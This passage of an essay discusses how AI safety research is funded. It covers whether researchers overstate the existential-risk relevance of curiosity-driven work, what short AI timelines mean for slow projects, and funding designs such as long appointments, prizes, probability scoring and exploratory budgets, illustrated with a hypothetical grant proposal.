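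Ngo has criticized practical safety work, complaining that "whole swathes of the field" do not even aspire to do the kind of work that could solve misalignment. A researcher who does practical work replied that several of its methods, such as monitoring the reasoning that AI systems write out, could make the difference between catastrophe and survival, even if nobody could be sure of this in advance. Both want to prevent a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether a method must come with an explanation of why it will keep working. Asking about their motives would therefore not help a funder choose between them.

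### Slow research under short forecasts

Which research is worth starting depends partly on when powerful AI is expected to arrive. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an update whose authors all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, it greatly changes the case for starting a project that needs ten years to produce useful results.

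Suppose Marta is choosing between a quick project that takes one year and is worth 1, and a slow one that takes five years and is worth 3. Either is worth nothing if it comes too late to affect the AI systems that matter. If she thinks there is a 90% chance of having time for the quick project, its expected value is 0.9. The slow project is better only if the chance of having five years is above 30%. If that chance is 10%, the slow project would have to be worth more than 9 to be the better choice.

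*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes the same point by comparing interpretability to doing fundamental physics with particle colliders to make a nuclear reactor safe when someone will switch it on in two hours. The comparison assumes that nobody can delay the start or speed up the physics, and either assumption could be wrong for AI. The AI Futures Project itself made an exception for a deliberate slowdown. Its forecast also concerns when AI will match the best researchers, which might not be when further safety research stops being useful.

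AI could also shorten Marta's slow project. If AI systems cut her five years to two and a half, she needs only a 30% chance of having two and a half years. But they might also make her own part unnecessary. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) describes designing and running experiments as the most obvious fit for the abilities AI is now gaining. It separates this from conceptual work, such as deciding what researchers should aim for and how to measure it. An AI agent could soon record by itself what a network does with thousands of sums, but someone would still have to judge whether addition is worth studying. Short forecasts may therefore count against slow experiments more than against slow conceptual work, although both would have less time.

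A researcher might also start slow work in the hope that AI will finish it. Resolution's plan depends on something like this, since it pairs theory with heavy investment in automation. The hope is reasonable if an unfinished theory would give AI systems a better starting point or help people check the results. It is less convincing as a defence of whatever someone was already doing. A researcher who relies on it should be able to say what she expects to hand over and why it would help.

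The same difficulty applies to Ngo's preference for curiosity. In Braun's thread, he wrote that he was more excited about creative and beautiful research than about ambitious research, because he expects it to uncover more important phenomena in the long term. Someone who expects decisive changes by 2028 can agree with him about the long term and still not want to fund such research.

Short forecasts also let outsiders check a researcher's motives, because they often appear in the same documents as the research plans. If Marta's introduction says that AI could threaten humanity within three years and her plan runs for ten, a reader can ask how the two fit together. She may have a good answer, such as that she thinks the forecast is probably wrong, expects AI to speed up the work, or is preparing for the chance that governments slow AI development. If she has never thought about it, the forecast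 probably had little to do with her choice of project. A plan that fits the forecast doesn't prove that the forecast motivated it, though, since people who are good at quick practical work would have chosen it whatever they believed about the future.

Her response to a new forecast is hard to interpret. A researcher who keeps working on the same question after forecasts put the danger sooner might be indifferent to it, but she might also lack the skills for anything more urgent. Changing direction was expensive for the NIH scientists Myers studied, and people who care about extinction also have to learn new methods when they switch. The funder's terms may make her response even harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy expected single projects in its 2025 call to last between six months and two years, so someone with a ten-year question already had to present it as a series of short projects.

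### How common the gap is

Nobody appears to have measured how many AI safety researchers explain curiosity-driven work by existential risk. The closest figures are counts of research topics. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects on offer at four training programmes in late 2026 and sorted them by theme. Such a count can show what senior researchers want newcomers to work on, and Garg thinks a project description is sometimes enough for an educated guess about the project's theory of impact. But students could choose the same project for different reasons, such as fear of extinction or enjoyment of the mathematics.

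The interviews and surveys about grant writing in other fields can't supply a figure for safety researchers either. There is no obvious reason safety researchers would be immune to the pressure to exaggerate, but they differ from most academics in ways that could raise or lower the figure. Many entered the field because they were worried about AI, and some accepted lower pay to do so, which should make it rarer for their stated motives to differ from their real ones. But they also depend on a few funders who share that worry, which makes it risky to admit that they don't.

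A useful survey would ask researchers confidentially how likely they think their current project is to reduce existential risk, and compare their answers with what they told their funders. This would measure fairly well how much their private confidence differs from what they told funders. The survey could also ask whether they would continue if they became convinced that the work had no bearing on the risk. Those answers would be a rougher guide to motive, because people are poor at predicting what they would do, and Ngo may be right that somebody like Olah has no exact proportion of motives to report.

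## How to protect the work without the gap

People who defend decoupling usually want researchers to have more time and more freedom to choose their questions. Some funders offer both openly. If research does well on those terms, other funders have a reason to offer them too, but its success would not show that researchers do better by hiding what they are doing.

### What researchers do with open freedom

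The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American foundation, appoints biomedical scientists for renewable seven-year terms, up from five years in the 1990s. It lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health have shorter review cycles and fund a defined project, and a scientist whose project fails may not get a renewal.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared how output changed among 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and among 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards. They gave more weight to award winners whose careers before the appointments most resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They estimated that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. HHMI scientists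 also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, and they moved into newer topics.

But HHMI's selection is highly competitive, and weighting can correct only for differences that show up in the records. If the selection panel knew that a candidate's unpublished experiments were going well, her later papers would look like an effect of the appointment. The extra failures count somewhat against this explanation, since scientists who were simply better would presumably fail less. The appointment also brought money and prestige, so the comparison can't show how much the freedom contributed.

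The HHMI scientists didn't have to disguise their work, and a group that relabels its own gets only some of the benefits they had. Marta might keep her topic by calling it deception research, but her grant would still end after three years. She could hardly tell the foundation that a bold idea had failed if she had never mentioned it. Defenders of relabeling can reply that HHMI supports very few people, and that for everyone else, a little freedom gained through concealment is better than none. Their case then depends on what other funders are willing to offer.

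Even a generous grant restricts researchers if they have to win it with a proposal. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (Franssen, Scholten and colleagues, 2018) examines eight awards in four successful Dutch research groups. Five were large project grants from the European Research Council or the Dutch Vici scheme, which both let researchers propose any topic. The other three were Spinoza Prizes, which reward past work and gave each of these winners €1.5 million for research without requiring a plan.

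The grant holders mostly proposed work that was already likely to succeed. One geoscientist won an ERC grant to develop a colleague's accidental finding, and said "the innovative breakthrough had already happened". A mathematician whose first proposal failed kept working on the problem until she could show that her approach would probably succeed, then won a grant. The proposals contained risky parts, but the projects could survive without them.

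The prizewinners spent their money on things that are hard to put in a proposal. A humanities professor built an encyclopedia with about 500 scholars from 40 countries, and shifted its focus as the material came in. Another geoscientist wanted to bring a geneticist into her group, but her managers refused to pay. She used the prize to cover the geneticist's salary for the first five years, although she had no record in genetics to show a review panel.

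Three prizes are too few to measure an effect, and the winners were already among the country's most successful researchers. Franssen and colleagues say that prizes are no substitute for project grants. Their comparison still helps identify what held the grant holders back. They too had flexible budgets, but they had to convince reviewers beforehand.

Researchers in large consortia with goals set by policymakers probably have even less room. Collaborative projects took 78% of the money in Horizon 2020, the EU research programme that ran from 2014 to 2020, according to figures Science|Business reported from an advisory group led by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese research minister. These projects had 11 participants on average, each with about €127,000 for three years. Heitor thinks the other 22%, most of which went to single recipients, had more impact, largely because of the ERC's autonomy.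 But the EU also uses consortia to help industry, and the ERC selects people with outstanding records, so his comparison has the same weakness as the one with HHMI.

### Changing what the proposal says

The easiest change for a funder is for applicants to say how likely they think their work is to serve its aim. Marta would write that her work has "about a one in fifty" chance of helping auditors, instead of writing that it "will" help them. The foundation would only have to read the number, and could then decide whether that chance is worth funding. Marta would bear nearly all the risk, because a reviewer may compare her figure with another applicant's "will". The number may also look more reliable than it is, since she may have no better grounds for one in fifty than for one in twenty.

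A funder can reward honest numbers by scoring them. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 60% chance that her method will work on a second network. A common scoring rule takes the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and squares it, so that a lower score is better. If she states 60%, her expected score is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

If she exaggerates and states 90%, it rises to

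0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33

After a single prediction, however, the exaggerated figure scores better than the honest one whenever the method works, which is 60% of the time. After ten independent predictions, it scores better only about 17% of the time. The funder therefore needs many short-term predictions from people who expect to apply again. It could hardly use this scoring for a one in fifty chance of a benefit years away.

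Applicants can also state that part of their budget is unplanned. If Marta asks for 20% of her grant to follow up whatever looks interesting, she can spend it on negative numbers without breaking a promise. This would permit a limited amount of the bootlegging that scientists already do. Even small sums can be useful. The geoscientist who hired the geneticist also offered €1,200 from her prize so that a visiting student could stay another month.

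The foundation risks only the declared share, but the arrangement can still go wrong. Reviewers looking for savings may cut that share first, or a group may describe its main project so loosely that the whole grant becomes exploratory. A fifth of a small grant also won't cover a salary. Doctoral students need a finished thesis, and in the Dutch geosciences group they worked on the safer parts of each project while postdocs took the riskier ones.

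Some AI safety funders set money aside for exploration across a whole programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has a tier of up to $300,000 open to exploratory projects and pilot studies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) includes open-ended "Bluesky" research in *Scaling Trust*, its programme of nearly £50 million on how AI agents can deal with one another securely. ARIA warns that it may make no awards in a given round.

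### Changing the terms of the grant

Longer grants and unrestricted grants solve different problems. A six-year grant gives Marta time to wait for a slow result but may hold her to her plan, while an unrestricted grant lets her change the plan but is too short for slow work if it lasts only a year. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy was willing to give general support to research organizations outside universities and start-up money to new academic laboratories. Other funders welcome unusual ideas but support them only briefly. CIFAR's *Four new Canadian research projects join the UK-led international AI Alignment Project* announces one-year grants, with a possible second year, for work that draws on game theory, statistics and physics.

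Either kind of grant is riskier for the funder, which may find out late that a group is making no progress. Longer grants also leave fewer openings for newcomers. A foundation that can support 60 groups at a time makes 20 awards a year if each lasts three years, but only 10 if each lasts six. The funder can limit its losses with a review halfway through, but if the reviewers expect publications by then, researchers will go back to safe projects.

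Several funders protect Marta only if they have different tastes. Suppose each of four funders has a 30% chance of losing interest in her topic, and any one of them could support her work alone. The chance that all four lose interest is under 1% if they decide independently, but 30% if they all follow the same trend. With several funders, she also has to write more applications and reports, and each funder may assume that another will pay.

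AI safety has fewer independent sources of money than it has funders. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA among its backers, and Schmidt Sciences and ARIA also run their own funding calls. The AI Alignment Foundation says it exists to back "bets that typical funding models neglect", but UK AISI and Anthropic have funded some of its work.

However, funders who pool their money don't always share the same priorities. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and says it will not influence which proposals win. It wants independent teams to explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas" that may not fit any one organization's plans. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, recipients of the first grants included economists at Yale and MIT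 who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. They could presumably apply as economists, without pretending to build tools for detecting deceptive chatbots.

Open support can also disappear. When UK AISI announced those grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By August it said on its website it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year. The Foresight Institute announced a shift of focus for its *Secure AI Grant*, a smaller programme, and said it would fund only a few exceptional projects in the next round. Honest applicants to these programmes still had to look elsewhere for funding.

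Some funders look for work that others neglect. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that AI companies favour research that suits their strengths and largely neglect alignment theory and interpretability work on small models. The fund has a reason to stress such gaps, because it is asking for donations. But Marta's study is interpretability work on a small model, so she could at least tell the fund exactly what she does.

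Wealthy individuals can fund research according to tastes that no institution has. *My 2025 donations (so far)* (Ngo, 2025) lists about $460,000 in grants. Ngo gave $360,000 of his own after selling some of his OpenAI shares, and allocated $100,000 on behalf of Manifund, a charitable funding platform. He first saw himself as donating on behalf of the AI safety community, but later decided to bet on his own research taste because he had only a tiny part of the community's money and had spent a lot of time developing unusual views.

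Ngo says three of the grants, worth $200,000 in total, relied on that taste. They went to the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, to Janus, who runs unconventional experiments on AI models, and to Sahil, who is developing what he calls live theory. Ngo admits he is confused about how likely Sahil's current plans are to achieve their aim. He would now give less to Apart Research, which runs safety hackathons, and nothing to a public debate he sponsored, because he chose both as things the community ought to fund.

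Ngo loses his own money if these bets fail, and he advises people without a few million dollars in assets not to copy him. His grantees don't have to repeat an institution's mission, though future applicants may learn to repeat his views instead. He gave to people whose conversation he finds productive, so a stranger with an equally good idea had less chance of funding. Private donors can also change course quickly. Ngo expected to spend most of his next year's budget on his own research assistants, partly to avoid being "beholden to any external funders".

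### Paying for people or for past results

A funder that chooses a person doesn't need a project description. Marta would show the foundation her earlier papers and say that she intends to follow her curiosity, so she would have no plan to depart from. The foundation would bear the risk that she had already had her best ideas. Without a plan to judge, it would also have to decide whether her curiosity was likely to produce anything useful against deception. Choosing people by their record also shuts out those who don't have one yet.

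Funders can help newcomers by hiding applicants' names from reviewers. *Starting grant with double-blinded review* draws on interviews with researchers who held such a grant for exploratory work. They described mainstream funding as conservative and controlling, and said the exploratory grant gave them flexibility and joy. But grant winners tend to like their grants, and their enjoyment doesn't show that they did better research. Anonymous review also brings back the proposal, which tempts applicants to oversell.

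Paying only for finished results requires the most from a funder, who gives up any say over the project. Marta would do her study, and the foundation would pay her if auditors found it useful. She would have no reason to exaggerate its prospects to the foundation, but she would carry all the risk. If the study costs $200,000 and has a one in fifty chance of success, the reward has to be $10 million for her to break even on average, and she would still have a 49 in 50 chance of losing the $200,000. An investor could cover the cost, but then she might exaggerate the study's prospects to the investor.

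Prizes for good research of any kind are easier to win, but someone else usually has to fund the research first. Franssen and colleagues note that the four Spinoza winners of 2017 already had three ERC Advanced Grants and two Vici grants between them. NIH arguably already pays for past results when it funds work that applicants have largely finished. If NIH acknowledged this, applicants could stop presenting completed experiments as plans, though newcomers would still need money to get started.

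### Marta's proposal, rewritten

An honest version of Marta's proposal to the foundation could read:

> I want to know how small neural networks represent numbers once they have learned to add. I have wondered about this for years and would study it even if it had no use. I think there is about a 1 in 50 chance that the work will help auditors check the figures an AI system reports. I put the chance that my method carries over to a large language model at 1 in 5, the chance that it is then reliable enough for an audit at 1 in 5, and the chance that auditors get the access they need and use it at 1 in 2. In the first year I will train 20 small networks from different random starting points, develop the method on one and test it on the other 19. I have already tried it on two networks and attach the dated records. The method passes on a network if it identifies the numbers at least 95% of the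 time. If it passes on fewer than 10 of the 19, I will report that the case for auditing has failed, and you can end the grant. Otherwise I will spend the second year testing it on a language model. I am asking for 20% of the budget for questions that come up along the way, which may have nothing to do with auditing. I have sent a similar proposal to one other funder and will tell you if it says yes.

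The foundation can check much of this. If Marta publishes her networks and code, someone else can repeat the test on the 19 networks. She can't move the threshold afterwards because it is in the proposal. Her dated records show what she had done before she applied. The foundation can also look at how she spent the 20% and, with her permission, compare her two proposals.

Listing the steps doesn't prove that Marta really believes the chance is 1 in 50, and multiplying several guesses can produce almost any total. But it lets other people make their own estimates, whatever she believes. An auditor who thinks companies will rarely allow the necessary access might lower the last figure from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10, which would make the overall chance 1 in 250.

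Some funders might even prefer the proposal without the auditors. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for new ways to find out which features a network represents internally, and for alternatives to the most widely studied technique. If Marta's method was new and might work beyond arithmetic, she could have applied on that basis.

### When candour loses the grant

If the foundation rejects Marta because a one-in-fifty chance of success is too low for it, her candour has served its purpose, and the money can go to a project with better odds. The case is harder when she loses to an applicant whose odds are no better but who wrote that their project "will" succeed. The foundation then gains nothing from her honesty, and she may have to lay people off.

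Marta can admit that her work has only a small chance of helping auditors and still say confidently that the experiments will work, if her pilot results justify it. She can also tell reviewers how she would rate familiar projects on the same scale. If she would give the best-known interpretability methods no more than a one in ten chance, her own one in fifty will look less like an admission of failure.

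She can ask the programme officer before applying whether exploratory work has a chance, or look for a funder that doesn't require a practical use, such as the ERC. In the Science for Policy podcast's *Eleni Zika on curiosity-driven research and its contribution to policy* (2023), Zika explains that the ERC awards grants on excellence alone and deliberately ignores usefulness to policy or society. She could also ask for a small pilot grant first, since a reviewer may more readily accept a low chance of success when less money is at stake.

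She may do all of this and still be rejected. The Alignment Project funded fewer than one in 13 of its first applicants, so even a slight disadvantage can be decisive. She also can't solve the problem alone, because each applicant gains by exaggerating, regardless of what the others do, much as each gains by adopting a popular label.

The foundation can remove much of that gain by making its own estimates. It could ask applicants to describe their experiments and the steps by which the work might help, then have the same experts judge the odds for every proposal. Applicants would then gain very little by writing that their work "will" help. The experts' time is expensive, and they may predict badly or favor the same fashionable ideas, but they have no grant at stake.

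If the foundation still wants the applicants' own numbers, it can keep them from the reviewers until the awards are final and compare them with the results later. A low number would then not hurt Marta's chances in the first competition. The foundation could also judge exploratory proposals in a separate pool with its own budget, where nobody has to claim a use. Applicants with weak applied projects may move into that pool, so its reviewers would still need to ask whether each question is good and whether the experiments could answer it.

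Honest applicants also need protection after they have won a grant. Suppose Marta's method works on only six of the 19 networks and she reports this, as she promised. If the foundation stops paying her the next day, other applicants will learn to set tests they can't fail. The foundation could promise six months' salary to any group that ends a project under its own stopping rule, and invite that group to apply again. This would cost less than funding a second year of work that Marta no longer expects to help auditors.
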